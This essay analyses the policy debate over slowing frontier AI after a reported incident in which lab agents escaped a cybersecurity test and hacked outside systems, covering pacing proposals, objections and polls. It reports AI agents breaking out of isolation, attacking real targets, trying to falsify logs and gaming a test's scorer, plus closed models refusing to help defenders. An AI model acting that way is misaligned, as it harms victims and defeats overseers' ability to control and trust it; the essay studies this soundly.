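The signatories wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately slow all frontier AI development, and they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask any company to slow down now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quoted Peter Wildeford, who had talked to many of the signatories: "they don't want a pause." He said they wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party to support it. Zvi Mowshowitz argued that this preparation has to come first, because companies and governments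 that wait until they need to slow down will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

Signing a letter like this commits nobody to anything, but the letter is still good evidence that worry about losing control is common among senior staff at rival companies, and not just among campaigners. It is harder to say how much of that worry came from the break-in. Altman called it the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally", as Dom reported in *The people building AI are asking governments to 'decelerate' the industry*. But the break-in gave a larger audience to an idea that already existed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had covered a similar proposal in early June, when Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro described a coordinated slowdown or pause in which laboratories could verify that their rivals had slowed or stopped.

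### Amodei's plan

Amodei (2026) made the most detailed case for pacing on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Two developments had convinced him that companies must slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He granted that it had injured nobody and cost little, but he thought that a more capable and equally misaligned swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might take over the internet with a lasting *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers. He gave no calculation for that forecast, so it is best read as an informed worry.

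Amodei also said he had not favoured slowing down in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study. He compared studying those models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he believes one or two extra years of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

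His September plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside experts, called *embedded evaluators*, the kind of access employees have, so that they could check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks similarly. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

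Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI followed. Altman stressed that pacing did not mean stopping, and The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reported his view that companies do not need to wait for legislation. He wrote that OpenAI now prepares a *safety case*, an explicit argument that a training run will be safe, before certain runs that it expects to make a model much more capable.

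The evaluators matter most, because without them nobody outside a company can tell whether it has slowed down. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz praised the commitment but reported that the laboratories were not giving evaluators the full access an employee has, partly to protect their intellectual property. That concern is understandable, but a regulator would face the same resistance.

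By 30 November Amodei wanted much of this in law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a model's release, and also its training or internal use.
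3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
5. An agency would set safety and security requirements for each level of capability, and would block models that reached a level without meeting them, even if no harm was imminent.

Amodei's plan covers internal use because of the summer's events. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so a law that applied only to models about to be released would not have covered it. In this respect, his plan fits the incident better than older proposals to license products.

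Under the fifth principle, Amodei prefers to block models based on what they can do, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), unlike treaty proposals such as MIRI's, which would cap the computing power used in training. More efficient training methods would not undermine a rule based on abilities, but such a rule depends on tests that reveal those abilities and on companies reporting them honestly. Mowshowitz doubted that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game.

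Amodei would let states pass stricter laws than the federal one. He would also keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the regulations.

### How a waiting period would slow self-improvement

The fourth and newest principle concerns the automation of AI research, which Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, divides into three stages. In the first, people design the experiments and grade the results with some help from AI. In the second, which he thinks the industry has reached, AI does most of the work under supervision. In the third, an AI system designs, trains and tests its successor with no human involved. Amodei called this last stage "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do" and wrote that today's models cannot do it, though they may soon be able to. He compared the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor,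 which keeps the chain reaction under control.

Suppose, for example, that a company uses Model A to help build Model B, which takes 160 days. Each new model doubles the speed of research, and every successor requires the same amount of work. If the company can use each model immediately, C takes 80 days, D takes 40 and E takes 20. If it must wait 90 days before using each new model, it finishes B on day 160 but keeps working with A until day 250. By then it has done a little over half the work on C, and with B's help it completes the rest in 35 days.

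| Model (invented example) | Finished with no wait | Finished with a 14-day wait | Finished with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Day 160 | Day 160 | Day 160 |
| C | Day 240 | Day 247 | Day 285 |
| D | Day 280 | Day 294 | Day 365 |
| E | Day 300 | Day 321 | Day 410 |

The 90-day wait lengthens the time from B to E from 140 days to 250. The 14-day wait adds only three weeks and matches the period Anthropic is trying out on its own models. Amodei said that period could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026).

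Even with the longer wait, the gaps between models in the example shrink from 125 days to 80 and then 45, because the rule restricts only the newest model and the company carries on with older ones that are themselves getting faster. People would have 90 days to study D before it did any research on its successors, but the company would finish E halfway through that period. If all work on a successor had to stop during the wait, new models would always be at least 90 days apart. Amodei's version is milder, so the regulator would probably have to use its power to lengthen the wait as research sped up.

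In practice, chip shortages and training time would slow every column, and later improvements might be harder to find. Enforcement would also be difficult. Anthropic exempts safety and security work from its own wait, and Amodei's law would probably include similar exceptions, but the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that auditors would need to recognise when a company is using AI to automate AI research. The project sees a further benefit in delaying such use, because it postpones the point at which a model could sabotage the research or train its successor to share its own aims.

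### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued that companies should keep building smarter AI but accept limits on how far a superintelligence exceeds people. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* quoted their warning that even if developers align an AI perfectly, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control."

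Amodei mostly fears models that pursue the wrong goals. Altman and Brockman are also concerned about a model with the right goals whose decisions people can no longer follow or correct. They would raise the limit as safety methods improve and as people become more capable themselves. They would also require developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold would depend on *monitorability*, meaning whether people can still tell what a model is doing. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

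They suggest setting the thresholds by combining other tests with *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). OpenAI calls it the closest thing it has to a model's IQ. However, Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code.

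Diario TI also pointed out that the essay doesn't specify a first limit, who would verify compliance or what the penalty would be for breaking the rules. Altman and Brockman rely on agreement between companies, whereas Amodei wants a law. According to OpenAI, a company that slows down alone can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same. Companies in an agreement without inspectors couldn't tell either, so Amodei's version is more complete.

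### Why not pause?

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are too large to give up, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The first reason applies only to a pause by America alone, so it doesn't count against the treaty that PauseAI and MIRI want. Mowshowitz therefore asked Amodei whether he would support a pause that included everybody. Amodei's other two reasons suggest that he would not, since they would apply even if every country took part. But he gives too little support for the third. Mowshowitz found no explanation of why Amodei thinks safe development is possible, or how he would find out in time if he were wrong.

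Amodei's argument about studying today's models also supports a pause more than he acknowledges. If current models are so informative, researchers could learn from them during a pause. Someone who prefers pacing has to think either that safety research needs a steady supply of more capable models or that the benefits of continued progress outweigh the added risk. Amodei clearly holds the second view, and his optimism about medicine is central to it. He writes that his father died of a disease that was cured a few years later.

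Critics of the November plan said that it would still allow the most dangerous work. Common Dreams quoted Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, as saying, "Nothing he proposes would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating". The invented example supports Yoon's claim for the waiting period but not for the plan as a whole, because a regulator that used the power to block models could stop a company completely.

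A regulator may not know when to use that power. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which studies how AI may develop, argued that judging models one at a time will fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become. They feared "safety-washing", in which companies carry on dangerously with official approval. The difficulty of measuring risk is the strongest objection to Amodei's plan, because three of his five principles depend on it being measured. The AI Futures Project's preferred system has a similar weakness. Independent assessors would enforce a maximum level of risk, such as less than a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, which the project admits would be hard to do competently. A company that stayed just under that limit for a year would also run a cumulative risk of about 11 percent, more than the 10 percent that MIRI's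 researchers consider unacceptable.

Some legislators want to go further than Amodei. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive regulations. Casar replied to Amodei's second essay that laws are better than blog posts. Sanders compared slowing down to easing off the accelerator while driving towards a cliff. His comparison depends on knowing where the cliff is, which Amodei and his critics disagree about.

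### The charge of self-interest

The people calling for a slowdown run the companies they want to slow, and critics on both left and right think this discredits them. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocked Altman for lamenting a problem he could do something about. Amodei's second essay appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's record stock market debut, and the company's shares rose on the day of publication. This suggests investors did not expect his proposals to ruin the business, although the shares had fallen the week before and one day's trading proves little.

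One version of the charge is that the rules would protect large companies from small ones. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argued that only the established laboratories can afford the lawyers, so they would write the rules and shut out the companies behind them (reprinted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). Amodei replied that this "has never been our intent" and that the rules Anthropic supports fall entirely or mostly on frontier companies. Hot Air, a conservative commentary site, disputed this, carrying the objection that sample legislation Anthropic had circulated in Congress set the threshold at 10²⁵ training operations, about a hundredth of what today's frontier models use. If that is accurate, the law would reach well beyond the frontier, but Congress could correct this by raising the threshold.

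Hot Air also claimed that the outside auditors are too close to Anthropic to be independent. Its more personal insinuations prove nothing, but it is reasonable to ask who would choose and pay the evaluators. Amodei would let governments employ them directly or license private organisations to do the work. Direct employment would answer the objection better, if governments could hire enough experts.

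Another view is that the companies talk about restraint while lobbying against it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agreed with much of Amodei's essay. But he pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October, which would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. The essay's fifth principle is almost the opposite. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slowdown.

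Amodei defends Anthropic by saying that it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety, most recently by delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks. He also argues for a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts good practices and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. He admits there is a tension in this strategy, since a company has more influence when it is ahead, but getting ahead speeds up the whole field.

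A company's motives bear on whether to trust its promises, but they don't determine whether a waiting period or a power to block models would work. Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Bullock suggested a fair test, which is to write the strong federal bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic supports it. He predicted that Anthropic would not, but said he would love to be wrong.

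### Groups that want binding rules

Some organisations with no stake in the industry reached a similar position. Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, responded to the Hugging Face attack after Nvidia, Microsoft and dozens of other companies announced a voluntary safety alliance. In the group's *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can't Work*, J.B. Branch argued that the attack should end the "illusion" that voluntary initiatives can replace government oversight. He wanted Congress to require safety testing, independent audits and incident reporting, and to let regulators remove AI systems that pose risks.

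His list overlaps heavily with Amodei's, but the last item would go further than either pacing or a pause. A regulator with that power could have withdrawn GPT-5.6 Sol after the attack, while a pause would have left it in use.

Branch's reading of the incident is mostly right. OpenAI set its own safeguards, missed its own warnings and decided what outsiders could investigate. One company's failure doesn't prove that self-regulation can never work, but the similar breaches at Anthropic and Meta make it harder to blame OpenAI alone. Not every rule on Branch's list would have helped, however. The attack began during a test of dangerous abilities, so a law that only required more testing could have led to more attacks of this kind unless it also set standards for containing the models being tested. The case for compulsory incident reporting is clearer. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian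 government about a breach it had already found, and it faced no binding deadline of the kind Branch wanted.

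## The case against slowing down

Within four days of Amodei's September essay, President Donald Trump, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had all rejected a coordinated slowdown. Opponents like them rely on four claims: China would gain, cures and other benefits would come later, nobody could police a pause or end it safely, and the summer's break-ins were ordinary failures that engineers can fix. The claims are independent, though people often treat them as one. Someone who finds the break-ins alarming can still oppose a pause because of China.

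### Rivalry with China

Trump put the argument most simply in his posts of 14 September, collected in *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (Edelson, 2026). He wrote "Whoever wins AI — wins!" and complained of a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres that he said pleased only China. He saw no need for new rules because the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory powers" over the companies. Leavy (2026) agreed with him two days later in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

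Zuckerberg gave fuller reasons in Meta's 10 August essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. He wrote that AI companies copy one another's innovations within months, so even a two-month lead is valuable, and that a policy that slowed American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models race ahead. He thinks falling behind would harm national security more, and for longer, than any specific problem in AI's development.

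Similar reasoning applies to a single company. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* estimates that removing any one company would slow the field by less than 10 percent, because its staff and computing power would move to competitors. If the most cautious company dropped out, it would also lose its influence over the others. The blog's author favours a coordinated slowdown, so he has no obvious motive to exaggerate this problem.

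Chinese companies learn a lot from American models, which weakens the claim that China would carry on at its present speed during an American slowdown. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* tries to measure how much they learn. Epoch AI, a research institute, puts Chinese models about seven months behind on average. But the leading American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much computing power, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that this advantage alone should put them about 13 months ahead. It attributes the difference to *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy.

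ChinaTalk applies this to two kinds of slowdown. If American companies held each model back for an extra six months before release, Chinese companies would lose about six months of fresh material, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would shrink America's lead, but by less than one might expect, because each improvement takes several times more computing power than the last. By a rough calculation from the same figures, if four doublings (a factor of sixteen) are worth 13 months, each is worth about three, so American companies that gave up half their computing power would lose about three months of their lead.

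These estimates rest on little evidence, as ChinaTalk acknowledges. Anthropic also says that new defences have cut the data available to distillers by 90 to 99 percent. If the defences hold, an American slowdown would no longer deprive Chinese companies of much, although America would have a longer lead to use up. A long halt by America alone would eventually exhaust any lead.

It is also unclear how hard China is racing. According to Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), some experts are sure that China wants to beat America at the frontier, while others think it concentrates on using existing technology and reproducing American advances. An American slowdown is much less risky if the second group is right. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more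 asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too.

Beijing reacted badly to Amodei's slowdown plan, but the plan was one-sided. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that his essay also urged Washington to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. China's anger at those terms is weak evidence of how it would respond to a treaty that bound both countries equally. But it does suggest that America will struggle to win Chinese cooperation on safety while trying to keep China behind.

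Campaigners give Trump and Leavy the same reply they gave to Amodei's first objection to a pause, which is that they want a treaty, not a halt by America alone. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) noted that even Amodei's milder plan included trying to bring in authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". Zuckerberg's objection applies more strongly to Amodei's proposed law, which would bind American companies whether or not China did anything similar. The dispute over a treaty is about whether China would sign and comply. Astral Codex Ten quotes Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, who supports work on such a treaty but concedes that nobody knows whether Chinese companies see the risks in the same way, and that each country would suspect the other of cheating.

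### The cost of delay

Slowing down could also delay medical cures. If more capable AI would produce a cure two years sooner, a slower approach would mean that some people die waiting for it, although nobody can say who they are. Zuckerberg makes the medical case in his essay. He and his wife set up Biohub, a research organisation, to help scientists cure or prevent all diseases this century, and he now expects this "much sooner" because of AI. He also hopes for personalised treatments for rare conditions and for AI systems that spend weeks or months testing a scientific hypothesis. Trump made an economic case, saying "Don't kill the Golden Goose!"

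Suppose, for illustration, that better AI would save a million lives a year once it arrived, so a one-year pause would lead to a million more deaths. With about eight billion people in the world, the pause would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than one in 8,000. People who put that chance at 10 percent will think a pause could easily do this. Opponents who make the medical argument must therefore also argue that a pause would hardly reduce the risk.

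Zuckerberg rejects the view that developers could make a single superintelligence safe for everybody if they took enough time, because people want different things and no system could serve them all. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone can build a perfectly benevolent ruler. But it gives little reason to doubt that extra time would help with the narrower problem seen in July, when agents broke into other people's computers and tried to falsify their logs, since nobody's values required them to do so.

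The harm to patients also depends on which research a pause would stop, and PauseAI and MIRI would both permit narrow medical research. Zuckerberg's own example of progress, a set of models of cells and proteins, is close to what they would allow. He also wants regulators to test and approve new treatments faster, which suggests that patients are waiting for more than better AI. He does not estimate how long a pause would delay any cure. But the argument is serious against MIRI's proposal, because many people whom better AI might have helped would die during a halt that lasted decades. It is much weaker against Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days.

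### Policing a pause and ending it

Opponents have some evidence that people can get around controls on AI. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in which resellers give Chinese customers access to Anthropic's Claude through foreign intermediaries. Some resellers also sell their users' conversations as training data. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad and obtain smuggled American chips.

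Zuckerberg himself, however, considers export controls on chips a success. This makes it harder to argue both that America must keep chips from China and that governments cannot track them. But export controls need the cooperation of a few suppliers, which is a somewhat different task from enforcing a treaty with inspectors inside the data centres of countries that distrust one another. Hashim thinks such inspections are technically possible and says some companies are already working on them, but he expects them to be hard.

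Overhang, the risk of a sudden leap when a pause ends, would remain a problem even if inspectors did their job perfectly. The mechanism has five steps:

1. The rules stop large training runs, but people carry on using existing models, so companies carry on buying chips.
2. Engineers design better chips, and researchers find more efficient training methods in small experiments that the rules allow.
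3. The most powerful model that somebody could train gets further and further ahead of the most powerful one that anybody has trained.
4. When the pause ends, every company can use the accumulated chips and methods at once, and each has a reason to hurry because its rivals can do the same.
5. The first new models skip the intermediate stages, where people might have discovered their faults while the faults were still small.

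The table gives another invented example, in which the number of available chips and the efficiency of training methods both double every year. The effective computing power available for a single model therefore grows fourfold each year. The pause lasts two years.

| Time since the start | Largest model with no pause | Pause lifted all at once | Pause lifted in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
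| 1 year | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 years | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 2½ years | 32 | 32 | 16 |
| 3 years | 64 | 64 | 64 |

When the pause ends all at once, the largest model becomes 16 times bigger. The danger comes from how sudden this jump is, since the model is no bigger than it would have been without a pause and safety researchers have had two extra years. A treaty that raised its limit every six months would reduce the biggest jump from sixteenfold to fourfold. PauseAI's limits on hardware and research would also reduce the progress that accumulates during the pause, and research would probably slow somewhat anyway, because researchers could not test their ideas on large models.

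The AI Futures Project has a gradual plan of this kind. As Astral Codex Ten summarises it, the leading countries would agree to slow down, raise AI capabilities carefully while using the systems for alignment research, and reach superintelligence within a decade or two. The plan's weakness is that countries would have to keep cooperating until the last step. A sudden collapse of the agreement would cause the jump in the middle column, and governments would no longer trust one another. Overhang is therefore a stronger objection to a fragile pause than to a durable treaty with a planned ending.

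In 2023, according to Astral Codex Ten, some people wanted to save a pause until AI could help with alignment research, when even six months would be valuable. The blog argues that this moment has arrived. It also points out that AI will always be more useful next year, so the same reasoning would justify waiting until it was too late.

### Competition and open models as the alternative

Zuckerberg worries more about who controls powerful AI than about the technology itself. He told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks others were discussing. In his essay, he imagines that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer and wins even when in the wrong. If everybody had one, he argues, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He applies the same reasoning to hacking, where widely available AI would help every organisation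 repair its own systems. On this view, a slowdown meant to prevent danger would create it if the best models stayed inside a few laboratories.

The Hugging Face attack fits part of this argument, because it came mostly from a model that OpenAI had not released and that had therefore not had the outside scrutiny a public release brings. But a wide release would also have given the model to every criminal who wanted it. Zuckerberg replies that defenders will have more computing power than attackers, but that is only a prediction. He would change his approach to biological weapons if harmful cases began to appear, which may be too late for the first victims.

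Recursive self-improvement poses a more basic problem for Zuckerberg's argument. He accepts that a self-improving system might become efficient enough to overtake everyone else combined while using only a fraction of the world's computing power. He proposes that companies devote most of their computing power to serving people, but by his own account, the rest could be enough for such a system to overtake everyone else.

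In September, Mark Zuckerberg argued that no coordination was needed. He wrote in a post, reported by ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), that every laboratory has the "responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely and faces "significant liability" if they cause harm. According to Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, he also expects trustworthy behaviour to become a selling point and supports independent evaluators. As an example, he cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model for several months without asking anyone else to do the same. Business Today's *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg says AI labs don’t need to slow down* reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, also wanted external evaluators and said that Meta was not prioritising a race for self-improving AI.

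Huang made a similar argument at a conference that week. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he said that safety is an engineering matter, that people can control what they have built, and that the market will punish companies that release unsafe products.

These incentives already existed when the break-ins happened. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) notes that the essay appeared days after news that a Meta model had hacked another company. Market pressure works when customers can choose between products, but Hugging Face could not have protected itself by buying a safer model, because OpenAI's agents attacked it during a private test. A victim can sue only if it knows about the attack, and at least two of Anthropic's victims did not know.

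Nvidia responded to the attack by promoting *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. On 27 July it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with Microsoft, Hugging Face and dozens of others. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* reports that closed commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to go through more than 17,000 of the agents' actions. Nvidia therefore asked regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and warned against blanket restrictions. Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes a later proposal for companies to share what they learn about threats.

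The complaint about refusals is fair, and a regulator that cared about security would want defenders to have good tools. But Nvidia's claim that the open model helped to "contain the intrusion" is doubtful. According to Astral Codex Ten, the agents had already taken what they wanted and left, and the Chinese model only examined the logs and did not identify the culprit. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort and adds that nobody can withdraw an open model after release.

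Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that a company's position tends to follow its business. Nvidia, which sells chips, gains from every additional model, while Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign an industry letter in favour of open ones. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, attacked the low threshold in Anthropic's sample legislation. OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, quoted his complaint that a startup that merely adapted a large open-weight model "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime".

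### Were the break-ins ordinary engineering failures?

Some opponents of a slowdown, and some critics of the industry, think the incidents have a mundane explanation. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety engineering at OpenAI, told an interviewer that the company had sidelined "very basic engineering practices" that would have prevented the attack, according to the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, from the security company Recorded Future, similarly argues that removing the models' safeguards may have been necessary for the test, but that OpenAI should then have compensated with stricter isolation, live monitoring and an automatic shutdown.

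Much of the record supports them. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, its staff let the test continue after an alert, and Anthropic's testing partner had left the internet connected by mistake. Recorded Future notes that the agents mostly used techniques familiar from human attacks and that most of their attempts failed. *Models Don't Go Rogue*, from the newsletter Cybernetic Forests, stresses that about 95 percent of the agents involved came from the internal research model. *On the Loose* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, counts the incident as an early case of AI going rogue but points out that the agents never copied themselves out of OpenAI's computers.

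Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher quoted by Astral Codex Ten, guessed that OpenAI had given some of the models no alignment training. If so, the attack could not show that such training fails. He worried that people concerned about AI risk would overclaim and look foolish later. He added that alignment training might not have prevented the attack anyway.

The test itself may have been badly designed too. David Spies, whose analysis Astral Codex Ten also quotes, argued that ExploitGym punished agents for finding a real weakness if it was not the one the designers had in mind, so an honest solution could fail. The agents' preoccupation with the scorer partly supports his argument. His explanation is still worrying, because if the tasks used to train models have similar flaws, the models learn that cheating is rewarded. OpenAI has admitted that some of its training rewarded unintended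 methods.

The engineering explanation does not fit all the facts well. A missing barrier explains how an agent got out, but not why it tried to or why, in the case of Claude Opus 4.7, it continued after recognising that its target was real. The agent that entered the Australian Medicare portal was doing ordinary research and had not been told to hack anything. Similar failures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also suggest a problem in how the industry trains and tests models, not just carelessness by one team. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist quoted by Scientific American, called OpenAI's test "totally normal". He still expected people to remember the incident as an inflection point, because models had become powerful enough for a failed test to damage real systems.

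The title of the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) can also be read as support for either side. "Normal accident" is the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for a failure that is almost inevitable in a complicated, tightly connected system. If Perrow's idea applies here, better engineering will make accidents rarer but won't eliminate them, and the damage will depend on how capable the models are when one occurs.

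The small damage in July is also only weak evidence of safety. Astral Codex Ten, replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, compared someone who infers safety from it to a patient with early cancer who takes comfort from having only a mild cough.

### Does the alarm serve the companies?

A more cynical view is that the whole affair was publicity. Some readers told Platformer's columnist this after the attack, and one called the news "a marketing pitch for their models". This is hard to believe, because OpenAI's agents broke into a business partner's systems, the company did not notice for days, and law enforcement became involved. OpenAI also did not choose when the news came out, since Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI admitted anything. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had paused training after the attack, which Astral Codex Ten considers an expensive way to get publicity, if he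 was telling the truth.

The milder charge is that the attack was real but the companies describe it in a way that suits them. Khlaaf calls it "convenient" for OpenAI to attribute autonomy or intent to its models, because this makes the models look powerful and shifts blame away from the people who ran the test. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Free University of Brussels (VUB), objected to Dwarkesh Patel's talk of successive "AI civilisations" among the agents, and the university published her complaint that OpenAI had encouraged such language. Their criticism also applies to the pause groups, who likewise present the agents as something their makers could not control.

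Platformer answers that a company can be responsible for models it does not fully control, and that the attack was such a case. This seems right, because OpenAI chose the test, the safeguards and the level of supervision, and the agents then did things it had not intended. Khlaaf's account is a good argument for holding OpenAI responsible, but it offers little support to Huang or Zuckerberg. If a leading laboratory neglects basic precautions despite strong commercial reasons to take them, there is reason to doubt that it will set a safe pace for itself.

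## Did the incidents change public opinion?

PauseAI's plan depends on voters reacting to a crisis and on politicians noticing, but polls from before and after the July break-in give little sign that the incidents increased support for slower AI development. Most Americans thought AI was developing too fast in September 2026, but majorities had wanted slower development since at least 2023. One of the largest measured shifts against AI came between April 2025 and March 2026, before anyone had heard of the Hugging Face attack.

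### The polls of September and October 2026

CBS News and the polling company YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, eight days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation and four days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans wanted AI development to slow down, but very few wanted it to stop completely. Most worried that models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use models to harm others. Most also thought America had to develop AI faster than China.

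In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults the same month, 55 percent called slowing AI development a good thing, 13 percent called it a bad thing, and about a third took neither side.

The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. Another 27 percent thought the pace was about right, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Interviews began on the day the Australian Medicare breach became public, so the answers could reflect almost everything people had learned over the summer.

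The 64 percent and 55 percent figures are compatible. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still doubt that slowing it on purpose would be good, perhaps because of China.

The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports on an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos. In it, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 65 percent for the loss of many jobs and 33 percent for human extinction. Hacking is the closest of these to what happened in July. However, one poll can't show that concern rose, and some respondents were probably thinking of criminals who use AI, not of agents acting on their own.

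### Majorities for slowing before the incidents

In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution, commissioned YouGov to survey 1,001 voters. Axios' *Exclusive poll* reported that 72 percent preferred to slow AI development down and 8 percent to speed it up. Vox quoted Jack Clark of Anthropic, who thought the results showed a gap between elite and popular opinion. Three years later, Clark and many of his colleagues were asking for ways to slow down, so part of the elite had moved closer to the public's view.

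Later polls found much the same. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported that 77 percent wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* mentioned the rivalry with China in its question, and about 80 percent still chose caution. Three polls in the first five months of 2026 asked whether AI was moving too fast: Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026), Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and an Economist/YouGov poll covered in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

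| Date | Respondents | Choice offered | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 1,001 voters | Slow development down or speed it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up | Axios |
| May 2025 | American public | Slowly and right, or quickly with mistakes | 77% slowly, 23% quickly | Axios |
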